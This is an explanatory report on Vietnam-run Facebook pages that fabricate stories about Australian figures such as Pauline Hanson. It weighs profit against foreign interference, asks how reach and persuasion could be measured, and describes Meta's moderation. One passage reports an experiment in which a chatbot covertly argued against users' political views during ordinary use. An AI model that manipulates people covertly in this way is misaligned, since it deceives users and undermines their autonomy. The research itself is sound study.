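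Vietnam's government is an obvious suspect because it already employs people to post online, but these pages don't seem to serve its interests. According to Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023), a military unit called Force 47 has around 10,000 members. It mainly protects the ruling Communist Party by posting large amounts of pro-government material, and it also publishes private details of the government's critics. Invented quarrels about Australian swimmers and footballers do nothing for the party. Hanson would also be an odd politician for Hanoi to promote, since she warned in her first speech to parliament, in 1996, that Asian immigrants might swamp Australia. Another government could still be responsible, because it could hire people in Vietnam as easily as an advertiser can.

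### What the offence requires

Section 92.2 of the Criminal Code, which parliament passed in 2018, contains the offence of intentional foreign interference. Its general form has four elements, and prosecutors have to prove all of them:

1. A person engages in conduct.
2. The person acts on behalf of a foreign principal or in collaboration with one, or a foreign principal directs, funds or supervises the conduct. Someone acting for the principal counts too.
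3. The person intends to influence an Australian political or governmental process, or the exercise of an Australian democratic or political right or duty. An intention to support a foreign principal's intelligence activities or to prejudice Australia's national security also counts.
4. Some part of the conduct is covert or deceptive, or includes a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces.

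The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. A second form of the offence covers trying to influence a particular person while hiding the foreign principal from them, so it also requires a foreign principal.

A foreign principal can be a foreign government or one of its authorities, a foreign political organisation such as a party, or a company that a foreign government controls. In Vietnam, that would include the Communist Party and Viettel, which the defence ministry owns. A private company isn't a foreign principal just because its office is in a one-party state.

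Two of the four elements are easy to prove for these pages. Publishing posts is conduct, and a fake newspaper with a false authorisation line is deceptive.

Intention is harder to prove. Under the Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Someone who invents a Hanson speech for the advertising money may not care how Australians vote, and prosecutors would have trouble proving that this person knew the story would influence them. However, section 92.3 also contains a lesser offence, with a maximum of 15 years in prison, for people who are reckless about such influence. Recklessness means knowing of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. An operator who publishes false political stories every day could well meet that test, even if money is the only motive.

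The main question is therefore whether the operator is linked to a foreign principal. A company that publishes only for money can commit the offence if a foreign ministry is paying it, so an operation can be both a business and foreign interference. People who act entirely on their own do not commit the offence, however strong their political motives. An employee who believes the client is an ordinary advertiser would normally have a defence, because the accused must at least know of a substantial risk that a foreign principal is involved.

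No published evidence connects the Australian pages to a foreign principal. The transparency records show which countries the administrators appear to be in, and the email addresses and websites lead to private companies. In the case that led to the first conviction under Australia's foreign interference laws, in 2023, Melbourne businessman Di Sanh Duong had planned to win influence with a federal minister through a hospital donation, and the jury heard about his contacts with bodies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Nobody has reported similar contacts for the people who run the pages.

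### FbTarget and BeeUp

The three imitation news outlets that AAP reported on link to soapspoiler.net. That site's contact page names BeeUp (which AAP spells "Bee Up") and the Hanoi page-management service FbTarget. BeeUp offers people who want to make money online "knowledge and solutions" based on what it calls "accumulated secrets".

BeeUp may run soapspoiler.net itself. But it also seems to sell advice and services, so a customer may run the site and have left BeeUp's details on the contact page. It was hard to choose between these explanations on the evidence AAP had in March 2026. Investigations in Europe have since shown that BeeUp publishes invented stories itself, which makes the first explanation more likely.

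Phương Linh (2026), in *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'*, describes how the Swedish fact-checkers Källkritikbyrån traced AI-generated posts to a company with 1,700 fan pages and 10 million followers. In the summer of 2025, a picture of an exhausted nurse called Inês drew more than 65,000 interactions in Sweden. Inês did not exist, and AI had generated both the picture and her story. One trail of such posts led to a page called Sverige Direkt, which had an American telephone number but an email address at a Vietnamese domain, embers.vn. The investigators found more Swedish pages using the same domain, and a nickname, Hupchao, helped them trace the company.

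Hupchao is the nickname of Ngo Dang Hung, BeeUp's chief executive, according to *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN’ers onterecht dood op Facebook* (Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues, 24 November 2026). The article presents the Belgo-Dutch investigation by Pointer, a programme of the Dutch public broadcaster KRO-NCRV, with the Flemish broadcaster VRT, Lead Stories and Nieuwscheckers, a fact-checking project at Leiden University.

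Vermanen and colleagues found 756 Dutch-language pages run from Vietnam, which published at least 931,000 posts in two years, or more than 1,200 a day. The posts falsely announced the deaths of at least 70 well-known Dutch people and 20 Flemish ones, including King Willem-Alexander and the cyclist Eddy Merckx. They attribute at least half of the pages and at least half of the false death reports to a company called BeeUp. Other companies may run many of the remaining pages. Szeto and colleagues' Canadian investigation had already identified a second Vietnamese company, HTV, in the same business.

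Vermanen and colleagues list AAP's March investigation among earlier articles about BeeUp. That is fair for soapspoiler.net, where the company's name appeared, but it doesn't extend to every Australian page with administrators in Vietnam. The evidence differs a great deal between the sets of pages:

| Pages | Published link to BeeUp | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch-language pages | Pointer attributes at least half of the 756 to BeeUp, and its chief executive admits that staff published false stories | BeeUp runs many of them |
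| Swedish pages | Addresses at embers.vn and the chief executive's nickname | BeeUp probably runs them |
| AAP's three imitation news outlets | BeeUp's name on the website they all link to | BeeUp runs them, or supplies whoever does |
| AFP's sports and human-interest pages | None | No conclusion about BeeUp |

AFP's report does not mention FbTarget or BeeUp, so an admission by BeeUp about its Dutch pages is no evidence about Swimming Secrets or Tennis Triumph.

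The email evidence from Sweden doesn't apply to AAP's pages, because the Swedish pages used embers.vn and the Australian ones used fbtarget.com. Soap opera gossip is a more suggestive link, since Lead Stories found it on the Dutch and Belgian pages and AAP's three pages came from an Emmerdale fan operation. But many content farms write about television. An investigator could test the connection by comparing the advertising identifier on soapspoiler.net with those on the websites that Pointer attributes to BeeUp.

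### What BeeUp's chief executive told Pointer

Hung had not answered questions from Swedish, Dutch, Belgian or Australian journalists. Pointer reached him with the help of a Vietnamese journalist, Vo Kieu "Bao" Uyen, and he agreed to speak on camera. He told Vermanen and colleagues that about 25 people work for BeeUp in Hanoi and that each makes posts for three or four countries. He said most of these countries are in Europe, which he called "fairly easy to exploit", and that other countries bring in too little money.

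He also acknowledged that his employees publish fake news, saying that "nobody checks the posts". Cedar News' *Leider Vietnamese bende reageert op massaal doodverklaren BN’ers* (2026), a short repost, reports that he admitted his team had falsely declared Dutch celebrities dead and that he blamed his employees for it.

Hung's admissions are more believable than his excuse, because he gained nothing by making them. A chief executive decides whether anyone checks the posts. The number of posts may explain why nobody did. If BeeUp's half of the pages produced half of the posts, that is about 640 a day, or about 26 for each of 25 employees, not counting any work for readers outside the Netherlands and Flanders.

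Hung's explanation of how BeeUp chooses countries fits a business, since a political client would care more about a country's politics than about its advertising rates. But someone hiding a government contract would give the same explanation. The interview is therefore only modest evidence that BeeUp has no political clients, though it is good evidence that BeeUp publishes false stories.

It also doesn't settle the Australian question, because "mostly in Europe" allows for some work elsewhere. Australia is a rich country where advertisers pay well to reach readers.

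### How the pages treat other countries

Comparing what similar pages publish in different countries is a better test of motive than interviewing their operators, because they can't easily tailor that content to suit an interviewer.

The best figures supporting the business explanation come from the Dutch pages. de Kanttekening's *Vietnamese bedrijven overspoelen Facebook met radicaal-rechts nepnieuws over Nederland* (2026) reports more than 40,000 misleading or invented posts about Dutch politics since late 2025. That is about 4 per cent of the network's 931,000 posts over two years. The share for the past year alone is probably higher, perhaps 9 per cent if the network posted at a steady rate. Either way, most posts were about other subjects. A false report that a television cook has died would do little for a political sponsor, but it attracts readers. NPO Radio 1's *Nep berichten over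 het overlijden van BN'ers levert marketingbedrijven in Vietnam geld op* (2026) also gives advertising income as the reason for these false death reports.

The political posts heavily favour the right. They often flatter politicians such as Geert Wilders, Lidewij de Vos and Mona Keijzer, and attack left-wing politicians and migrants. But De Kanttekening reports that the makers are motivated more by money than by ideology.

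British examples are gentler. da Costa's *How AI-Generated “Good News” Is Used To Manipulate Voters At Scale* describes an investigation by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, into about 100 invented stories on pages such as "Britain Awakens" and "Political Brief UK". The people managing the pages were mainly in Vietnam. In one story, which drew more than 4,000 comments, Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, bought a failing dog shelter and saved its 47 animals. In other posts, he gave up first-class seats to veterans, or the former Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak was recovering in hospital. Together the stories drew more than 380,000 reactions.

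Full Fact's editor, Steve Nowottny, was struck that the posts used empathy instead of outrage. Stories about rescued dogs don't set communities against each other, so they are hard to reconcile with a plan to destabilise Britain, though they could still help Farage. The Australian pages have used the same kind of story, such as the invented one about Hanson giving away almost $500,000. An operator who switches between anger and kindness is probably looking for whatever gets a response.

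In North America, the stories support more than one political side. The Canadian study of 340 pages found templates used for politicians from opposing parties. The insult that Hanson supposedly threw at Albanese had earlier been attributed to Mark Kelly, a Democrat, with the Republican vice-president as its target. Lead Stories has found at least 300 pages aimed at Americans, with stories about more than 500 celebrities, from the rapper 50 Cent to New York's left-wing mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Some praise their subjects and others attack them. AFP also found more than 30 baseball pages, mostly run from Vietnam, that published false political claims before the 2025 World Series.

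Lee describes a similar page, Northern Ocean, which promised "real-time breaking news" and invented stories about New Zealand politicians. Advertising revenue is a simpler explanation for all these pages than a shared sponsor, even though different companies probably run them. A sponsor with interests in all these countries is possible, but it would need a reason to care about New Zealand politics, dog shelters and Dutch television.

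### Why Hanson appears so often

The best evidence against the business explanation is an image count by ABC NEWS Verify from March 2026. According to RMIT's summary, the team analysed about 370 images that 14 accounts posted in one week. More than half showed Hanson, usually as a crusader against her opponents, while Albanese was portrayed less favourably. If the operators only wanted clicks, one might expect them to spread their posts across more politicians.

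In fact, following the clicks can produce this kind of concentration quickly. Suppose a page starts with equal numbers of posts about five politicians. Each week it divides its posts according to how many clicks each politician brought in the week before. If a post about Hanson gets 30 per cent more clicks than a post about any of the other four, her share of the posts after *n* weeks is

1.3ⁿ / (1.3ⁿ + 4).

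Hanson's share begins at 20 per cent and reaches 55 per cent after six weeks. With an advantage of only 10 per cent, it takes 15 weeks to pass half. The percentages are invented, but they show that a small difference in popularity is enough to take her share past half, even if nobody at the page likes her or knows who she is.

The Indonesian woman the Guardian interviewed has no known connection with the Vietnam-run pages, but her case shows that a foreigner may seek out Hanson's supporters just to make money.

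Some of the Hanson stories also invented a collapse and an illness. These presumably brought clicks, but a campaign to put her in government would be unlikely to suggest that she was too ill to serve.

The count covers only one week, and accounts that copy each other don't make 370 separate decisions. The count also lacks a baseline. Hanson was in the news because One Nation's support had surged, so genuine Australian pages may also have posted about her unusually often that month. Counting the images on, say, 14 popular Australian political pages in the same week would show how much of the attention was unique to the foreign accounts.

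Audience demand alone is also too simple an explanation, because the operators helped create the audience. One of the Vietnamese accounts set up a Facebook group called "Team Pauline Hanson", which had almost 50,000 members before it disappeared. Once someone has gathered that many Hanson supporters, the next Hanson story will do better than a story about anyone else. Both a business that wanted reliable readers and a political campaign that wanted reliable supporters would build such a group.

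The rightward lean of the pages about Australia, Britain and the Netherlands is still unexplained. Supporters of anti-establishment parties may be more willing to trust an unfamiliar page over a newspaper, or stories about migration may simply draw more comments. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested on these pages. A sponsor who favours the radical right in several countries would produce the same pattern. The American and Canadian stories are evidence against such a sponsor, but only if the same people are behind the pages about all these countries.

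On balance, audience demand can explain Hanson's prominence, and the ABC's count doesn't make a political sponsor much more likely. More useful evidence would come from a period when seeking clicks and seeking political influence required different posts. If posts about Hanson stopped getting responses, a business should soon switch to someone else, so an operator who kept publishing them for months at a loss would need a motive other than profit.

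Outsiders can look for this in public data by recording each post's subject and the reactions to it, and by watching what the pages do around elections. Victoria held a state election in November 2026, but the stories AAP FactCheck reported from that month were about Kevin Rudd and Helen Haines, both federal political figures. This is weak evidence that the operators weren't trying to influence the state vote, because fact-checkers see only some of the posts.

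### Records that would settle the matter

Posts can make either business or foreign interference the more likely explanation, but the offence depends on who directed or paid for the posts, and that information is in private records.

| Record | Who has it | What would suggest a business | What would suggest a foreign principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | The operator and its bank | Income from advertising companies and Meta | Payments from a state or party body, perhaps through a middleman |
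| Contracts and messages with clients | The operator and its clients | No client, or an ordinary commercial one | A client connected to a government chooses or approves stories |
| Instructions to staff and AI prompts | The operator | Choose whatever got the most clicks | Keep to certain politicians or claims whatever the clicks |
| Login and administrator records | Meta | The same staff run celebrity and soap opera pages | Accounts or devices that Meta has already tied to a state operation |
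| Company ownership | Vietnam's business register | Private owners | A ministry, party body or state company in control |

Advertising payments alone wouldn't clear an operator of foreign interference, because a company with advertising income can also have a government client. Investigators would need the full bank statements to look for money that came from anyone other than advertising companies. Estimates of what pages earn are too rough for outsiders to tell whether advertising covers BeeUp's wages.

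FbTarget's customer records would help investigators find out who ran AAP's three pages, and so whose bank statements to request. Meta may already know who ran them, since it can see which accounts managed the pages and what else those accounts ran. That is how it connected the Myanmar pages to two telecom companies.

Journalists can't compel anyone to hand over these records, but they can check who owns FbTarget and BeeUp and ask both specific questions. Hung has spoken to reporters once. An Australian newsroom could ask him whether BeeUp owns soapspoiler.net, who chose the stories about Hanson, and whether anyone other than an advertising company or Meta has ever paid for a post.

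## How to measure who is reached and what it does to them

Dali Kaafar told Reinwald that political disinformation has a real impact even when the motive is commercial. To measure that impact, an investigator would need to find out how many Australians saw a page's posts, how many believed them and whether anyone voted differently, which takes much more work than reading the page's follower count.

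### Followers, reactions and views

In March 2026 the three imitation news outlets that AAP reported on had more than 36,000 followers between them, equal to about 0.2 per cent of Australia's 18 million enrolled voters. The number of Australian followers is probably lower, because the pages used to be about Emmerdale and many followers may be British viewers who never noticed the change. Anyone who followed all three pages is also counted three times. But the audience could be larger than the follower count, because Facebook also recommends posts to people who don't follow a page.

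The "Team Pauline Hanson" group had almost 50,000 members, according to RMIT. Membership is better evidence of interest in Australian politics, since people presumably joined because of the name. The count doesn't show how many members read the posts or lived in Australia, and Indonesian creators join Hanson groups to make money. ThreatCluster's *Foreign Influence*, a short summary that gives little evidence, links paid Indonesian accounts to support for One Nation and mentions a page with 117,000 members.

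Reactions, comments and shares at least show that somebody responded to a post. The 340 pages in the Canadian study by Lavigne and colleagues averaged about 267 of these interactions a post, but almost all posts may have received far fewer. If 990 out of 1,000 posts got 20 interactions each and the other ten got 24,720 each, the average would still be 267. An investigator should therefore also report the median and the share of interactions that went to the top 1 per cent of posts, which in this example are 20 and 93 per cent.

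Fact-checkers tend to notice stories that have already spread, so the stories they write about are a poor guide to the typical post. The roughly 100 British stories that Full Fact examined drew about 3,800 reactions each, about 14 times the Canadian average for all interactions.

Some interactions may also come from abroad or be fake, as with the early likes on the telecom news page in Myanmar. An investigator can get a rough estimate of how many by opening the profiles of 200 randomly chosen commenters and counting those who seem to be real people in Australia. People can lie in their profiles, but if most of a page's commenters appear to live in Java, it clearly has fewer Australian readers than you would think from its totals.

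A view means Facebook displayed a post on someone's screen, whether or not the person read it. Copies of the false story about Mollie O'Callaghan drew several million views. If the total was three million and each person saw the story five times, it would have reached 600,000 people, some of them overseas.

Adding up several pages' audiences creates more double counting. AAP's *Viral Pauline Hanson documentary is a foreign disinformation falsehood* found the same claim on at least eight foreign-run pages. If eight such pages each had 11,000 followers, the median in the Canadian study, their combined following could be between 11,000 and 88,000 people, depending on how many followed more than one page.

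Researchers often measure misinformation by counting links to known unreliable websites. *False memories to fake news* (2026) argues that this method misses falsehoods posted without such a link and treats everything an unreliable source publishes as false. Both problems arise with the Vietnam-run pages. They usually put the link in a comment, while the post itself contains the invented quote, and they also publish some true stories.

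Only Meta can count how many different Australians saw posts from a whole set of pages, because it knows which accounts Facebook showed the posts to. Researchers can apply to use the Meta Content Library, a search tool that includes view counts for public posts, but they can't tell from it how many views came from the same people.

### Harm to the people in the stories

A false story doesn't need a large audience to do harm. Nathan Merritt, a former South Sydney Rabbitohs player, revealed in March 2026 that he had terminal cancer. Keith Munro, president of the Redfern All Blacks, one of Merritt's former clubs in Sydney, told Reinwald and Banfield that, days later, the club's staff were calling and messaging each other about a fake family statement announcing Merritt's death.

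After the false report of Tui Kamikamica's death, Melbourne Storm said its players and staff had seen and shared several such posts, and called the content particularly disturbing.

Other posts on the football pages damaged reputations. They falsely claimed that players such as James Tedesco and Marcus Bontempelli had refused to take part in diversity campaigns, and that Melbourne coach Steven King wanted LGBTQI fans banned from the Melbourne Cricket Ground. An AI-generated picture showed Brisbane Broncos supporters giving a Nazi salute. Such posts can also hurt people they don't name, such as a gay supporter who believes that King doesn't want people like them at the ground.

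Anne Kruger, who studies online disinformation at the University of Queensland, told Reinwald and Banfield that football suits these pages because supporters are so attached to their clubs and players. Fans are also used to news of injuries, which makes an invented illness easy to believe.

Politicians and their staff have also had to deal with questions about the fabrications. Hanson's office received calls about her supposed collapse, and both she and Peta Credlin told the ABC that they had been forced to answer public enquiries about deepfakes. *Foreign trolls target Bob Katter with AI-generated health scare* (Elmas, 2026) describes how a page called Outback Politics invented a medical emergency for the Queensland MP and a plea from his family for privacy.

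Nobody has published how many people contacted these offices. An office or club could easily log the date of each call, the story the caller had seen and what the caller believed. Over a few months, the log would show which stories upset people enough to call, which a count of reactions can't show.

### Whether readers believe the stories

Journalists usually judge whether people believe a post by reading the comments. One commenter wrote "Well done Pauline" under an AI-generated picture of Hanson. Women's Agenda's *AI deepfakes are warping Australian politics* concluded from such comments that far too many people were taking the image at face value. Many of them probably were, but a committed Hanson supporter might write the same thing under any picture of her. Readers who doubt a story may also scroll past without commenting, so the comments can make an audience look more gullible than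 it is.

Calls to an office or a club are better evidence, because the callers acted on what they read. But callers are a tiny and unusual part of the audience, so researchers can't use their calls to estimate what share of readers believed the story.

A survey could help measure whether the pages affected what people believe, provided that it included some stories that had never circulated. This is necessary because some people will say they remember and believe almost any plausible headline. If 12 per cent of respondents believe that Hanson collapsed in parliament, and 10 per cent believe a similar story that the researchers made up, only the difference of two percentage points suggests that the pages had an effect. The researchers would have to tell respondents afterwards which stories were false. Nobody appears to have published such a survey about the Vietnam-run pages.

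### Whether the stories change votes

Ika Trijsburg of the Australian National University told Chen and colleagues that the flood of polarising themes online can sway how people vote in local politics, because local politics is "much less entrenched". This is plausible, since a voter who knows little about a state candidate has little to weigh against a false story. But most of the invented stories are about Hanson, Albanese and other famous federal politicians, and many voters made up their minds about them long ago. Trijsburg's argument is therefore weaker for these pages than it would be for pages that invented stories about state candidates.

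Other claims of an effect also lack measurements. T. J. Thomson of RMIT, quoted in News Times' *Rise of AI slop and ‘pink slime’ journalism poses risk*, thinks this kind of AI-generated content benefits parties that promise radical change and probably favours One Nation. Klan writes that One Nation's surge "corresponded with" masses of propaganda for the party, but the party's popularity may have attracted the content farms. OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Targets Australian Politics* (2026) describes the Vietnam-run pages as "potentially influencing" elections, but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

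Research on who sees false news gives some reason to doubt that it wins many votes. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1 per cent of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 election. In *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025), unreliable sources made up 5.6 per cent of all exposure and reliable ones 18.3 per cent. A study of 208 million American Facebook users, summarised in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), found that conservative audiences preferred most of the misinformation sources. If Australians are similar, the people who see the most invented stories about Hanson mostly like her already.

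Experiments can measure how much a message changes people's minds, but their results vary widely. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) gave Americans articles that the language model GPT-3 had written in imitation of real foreign propaganda. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

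| Experiment | What people received | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | One AI-written propaganda article | One sitting | 43.5% agreed with its claim, against 24.4% who read no article |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | One sitting | 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question |
| Velez and colleagues | Occasional hidden arguments | Eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point |
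| A *Nature* study of X, summarised by RMIT | X's recommended posts instead of posts in time order | Seven weeks | Nearly 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues favoured by Republicans |

A standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between one person's answer and the average. The openly persuasive conversation shifted people's answers by about a third of that gap, and the hidden arguments shifted them by about a thirtieth. The estimate of 1 percentage point is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

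Researchers measured the two large effects in people they had paid to read an article or hold a conversation, whereas Facebook users can scroll past a post. The hidden arguments are more like Facebook posts because they were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, and came up while people were doing something else. But a chatbot's remark about welfare policy is less dramatic than a report that a senator has collapsed.

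A shift in opinion may not produce the same shift in votes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, but they note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour don't always correspond.

Readers' expectations also affect how much AI persuades them. In the two experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, with 1,992 and 1,216 people, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a warning beforehand made AI less persuasive. Facebook users who think they are reading a newspaper or a swimming fan page have not had such a warning.

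### Whether months of repetition add up

The pages post every day for months, so a single-session experiment could miss most of their effect. Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week and found no build-up in the effect. They also compared the third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument with the third whose conversations had offered the fewest. The first group went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the second had 0.78, but the first group's opinions moved no further than the second's.

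Some of the effect seems to wear off. In a separate test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Repetition might therefore mainly make up for forgetting.

But two short conversations in eight weeks involve little repetition. At 11 posts a day, the Facebook page The Australian would have published 616 posts in that time, and a loyal follower might see dozens of stories in which Albanese is corrupt. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of this much repetition.

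The study of X is the strongest evidence here that weeks of exposure can change political views. People who switched to the recommended feed were also more than 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The feed led them to follow more right-leaning accounts, which they kept following after switching back. But an American experiment listed in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* gave people more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and their political attitudes did not change. In both experiments, the researchers changed much of what people saw. A few Vietnam-run pages make up a smaller part of most people's feeds, so their effect is probably smaller than the effect found on X.

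It also matters whether a message challenges or reinforces what people already think. Velez and colleagues' chatbot challenged people's views, whereas many of the Vietnam-run pages give Hanson's supporters more reasons to support her. That could make them angrier or more certain without winning her any votes. If voting were voluntary, it might bring more of them to the polls, but Australians have to vote.

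### Victoria's election in November 2026

Researchers and officials were worried before Victoria voted on 28 November. The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reported that Jeff Pope, Australia's election regulator, had warned that AI was boosting misinformation. In a Monash University statement, republished as The AIMN's *How AI ‘pink slop’ is hijacking Australian news and threatening election integrity* (2026), Fan Yang of the University of Melbourne called misuse of AI a significant threat to political discourse but said its full effects "are still not clear".

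At least one Vietnam-run page published a story about Victorian politics during the campaign, so that month's targets were not all federal figures. On 9 November Pacific Ledger claimed that Premier Jacinta Allan had turned against Albanese, and the linked website added that she had publicly called for him to go. Elmas, in *Disinformation pages invent feud between Anthony Albanese and Jacinta Allan*, found no record of this, and Allan had lost the premiership to Ben Carroll in July. Several other pages shared the story. It would have been a strange way to influence the state vote, because it was about the federal party's leadership and named the wrong premier.

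*Victoria state election result is a call for change* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that, with 63 per cent of the vote counted, Labor had 18 per cent, down from 37 per cent in 2022. The Liberal-National Coalition was heading for as many as 70 of the 88 lower house seats, and One Nation had about 20 per cent of the vote. Pearlman points to anger over living costs, housing and unemployment.

The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much the pages could have contributed to Labor's 19-point fall. In Velez and colleagues' study, the effect was about 1 percentage point overall, and about 2 when calculated only for people whom the chatbot reached with its arguments. If invented stories had the same 2-point effect on Victorian voters who saw them, all of it against Labor, they would have needed to reach almost half of the state's voters to explain even a twentieth of the fall. With the highest effect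 in the researchers' range, they would still have needed to reach about 13 per cent.

The stories could still decide a very close seat. Suppose 5,000 of an electorate's 50,000 voters see them, and 2 per cent of those 5,000 switch from one leading candidate to the other. Those 100 votes would change the margin by 200. Nobody has shown that this happened in any Victorian seat.

Election results alone can't separate the pages' influence from that of everything else in the campaign. Cedar News' *Victorian Labor's multi-million-dollar social media ad spend revealed* (2026) reports heavy online advertising by Labor, while analysts thought Liberal and One Nation content was getting through to voters better. Comparing seats by how many people saw the invented stories wouldn't solve the problem, because Facebook would probably show more of them in places where Hanson was already popular.

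### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could separate the pages' effect from existing support by choosing at random who sees the posts. Meta would invite Australian adults to take part and, starting eight weeks before an election, hide the identified pages' posts from a random half of those who agreed. After the vote, it would hide them from the other half. All participants would answer the same short survey before, during and after the campaign about the stories, the politicians and their vote.

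Although this design only removes false stories, leaving them visible to half the participants is hard to defend once Meta knows they are false. It could be acceptable if the study covered only pages that Meta would otherwise have left up, but an ethics committee would have to decide.

The study would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* in the share *p* who vote for a party, each half needs roughly

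16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² people.

To detect a difference of 2 percentage points in the vote for a party with 20 per cent support, a study needs 6,400 people in each half of its sample. If only one participant in ten would normally see the posts, the average difference shrinks to 0.2 points and each half needs 640,000 people. Only Meta can find enough people who have recently seen the pages, so it would have to help researchers recruit them.

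Meta would also need to supply:

- the permanent identifiers of all the pages, including those it has removed or their administrators have renamed
- a record for each participant of which posts appeared, when they appeared and whether the person clicked
- copies of the same stories in groups and on other accounts, since hiding the original page wouldn't hide those
- the number of distinct Australian accounts that saw the posts each week, by electorate if possible
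- the number of interactions from accounts that Meta considers fake or believes to be abroad.

Meta has shared data on this scale before. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* lists an American study by Allen and colleagues (2024) that used Facebook data on 233 million people and two experiments with 18,725 participants. The researchers estimated how much different posts about vaccines lowered people's willingness to get vaccinated, and combined this with how many people had seen each post. Posts that fact-checkers had not flagged, many of them true but misleading, lowered willingness far more in total than flagged falsehoods did, because many more people saw them.

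An Australian version of that study would be cheaper than an experiment that hides posts for eight weeks, and could start with a few hundred stories that AAP FactCheck has already saved. It would show which stories changed opinions and how many Australians saw them, but it would miss the effect of following such a page for months. New South Wales votes in 2027 and the next federal election is due in 2028, so researchers would have more time to prepare the longer experiment for the federal vote.

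## How pages are reported and removed, and how they return

Meta doesn't normally remove a page just for publishing an invented story, so a complaint is more likely to succeed if it names another rule that the page breaks. Meta can remove a page without knowing whether it has changed any votes. The four main routes are a user's report, an impersonation complaint, a fact-checker's rating and an investigation of inauthentic behaviour. Meta uses that last term for misleading users about who runs a page, what it is for or how popular its content is.

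### User reports and impersonation complaints

Anyone on Facebook can report a post or a page. Reporting a story as false rarely gets it removed, but it can bring the story to a fact-checker's attention. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company's software uses such reports, along with comments that express disbelief, to find posts that may be misinformation. Meta may then show a post lower in the feed until someone has checked it.

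Users can instead report a page as spam. Meta's *Spam* policy bans posting at "very high frequencies", buying or selling pages, and links that promise one thing and deliver something substantially different. These rules are hard to apply to the pages. Meta gives no figure for how many posts are too many, and outsiders can rarely prove that someone sold a page. A post that promises a "shocking statement" from Alex de Minaur may well link to one, even though somebody made it up.

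An impersonation complaint is stronger if a page has taken somebody's name. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy forbids using another person's or organisation's name or image to deceive people, and speaking as them without permission. The newspaper The Australian could complain about the page that used its name, and so could the Australian Christian Lobby, which the page falsely said had authorised it. Meta also considers repeated name changes, like those of the former Emmerdale pages, and misleading profile details, like the American hotels listed on the pages AFP examined.

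The page Swimming Secrets does not pose as anyone, so the swimmers it misquotes have a weaker case that it is impersonating them. Meta's example of impersonation is creating a page or profile in someone's name, though the swimmers could argue that an invented quotation speaks in their voice.

### What a false rating does in Australia

AFP and AAP FactCheck can rate a post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Outside the United States, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, a post rated False stays on Facebook with a notice that gives more context. Meta stops recommending the post, doesn't allow it in advertisements and may show it to fewer people. It also warns users before they share the post.

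If a page repeatedly posts stories rated False or Altered, Meta penalises the page for 90 days. It moves all the page's posts lower in the feed, stops recommending the page and doesn't let it advertise or earn money from Meta. The page's website can still earn money through an ad exchange. Meta doesn't publish how many ratings count as "repeatedly".

Meta last updated these rules in April 2025. They apply in countries outside the United States where Meta has fact-checking partners, which still include Australia, though the rules don't name it. A False rating there should therefore limit the spread of an invented Hanson story without removing it. Losing recommendations probably hurts a page more than any other penalty, because clickbait pages can get most of their readers through them.

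A rating also covers identical and nearly identical copies, which Meta's software looks for. Meta generally doesn't put notices on posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. A rating for the insult Mark Kelly supposedly threw at JD Vance therefore wouldn't automatically carry over to the version with Hanson and Albanese, so fact-checkers would have to rate each version.

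Meta reported that 47 per cent of Facebook users in the EU who started to share fact-checked content in the second half of 2024 stopped after seeing a warning. Some might have changed their minds anyway, so the warning's effect is probably smaller. During those six months, Meta used more than 150,000 fact-checking articles to label over 27 million pieces of content, about 180 for each article, by matching copies of content that fact-checkers had already reviewed.

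### How the United States differs

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end fact-checking in the United States. It has since stopped reducing the spread of fact-checked posts for people there, apart from some hoaxes, and stopped penalising US-based accounts for sharing them. Neither change applies when an Australian reads a Vietnam-run page, because both the reader and the account are outside the United States.

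American users now see Community Notes, which other users write, instead of fact-checkers' notices. Notes carry no penalties, so a page can receive any number of them and still be recommended and paid. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5 per cent for X's older notes program.

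Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under fact-checking, and that its program needs time. Both sets of figures can be right, because users may be writing notes on posts that fact-checkers wouldn't have chosen. AFP examined hundreds of false claims on baseball pages in October 2025 and found no visible notes on any of them, which is a better guide to how the program handles invented stories on Facebook.

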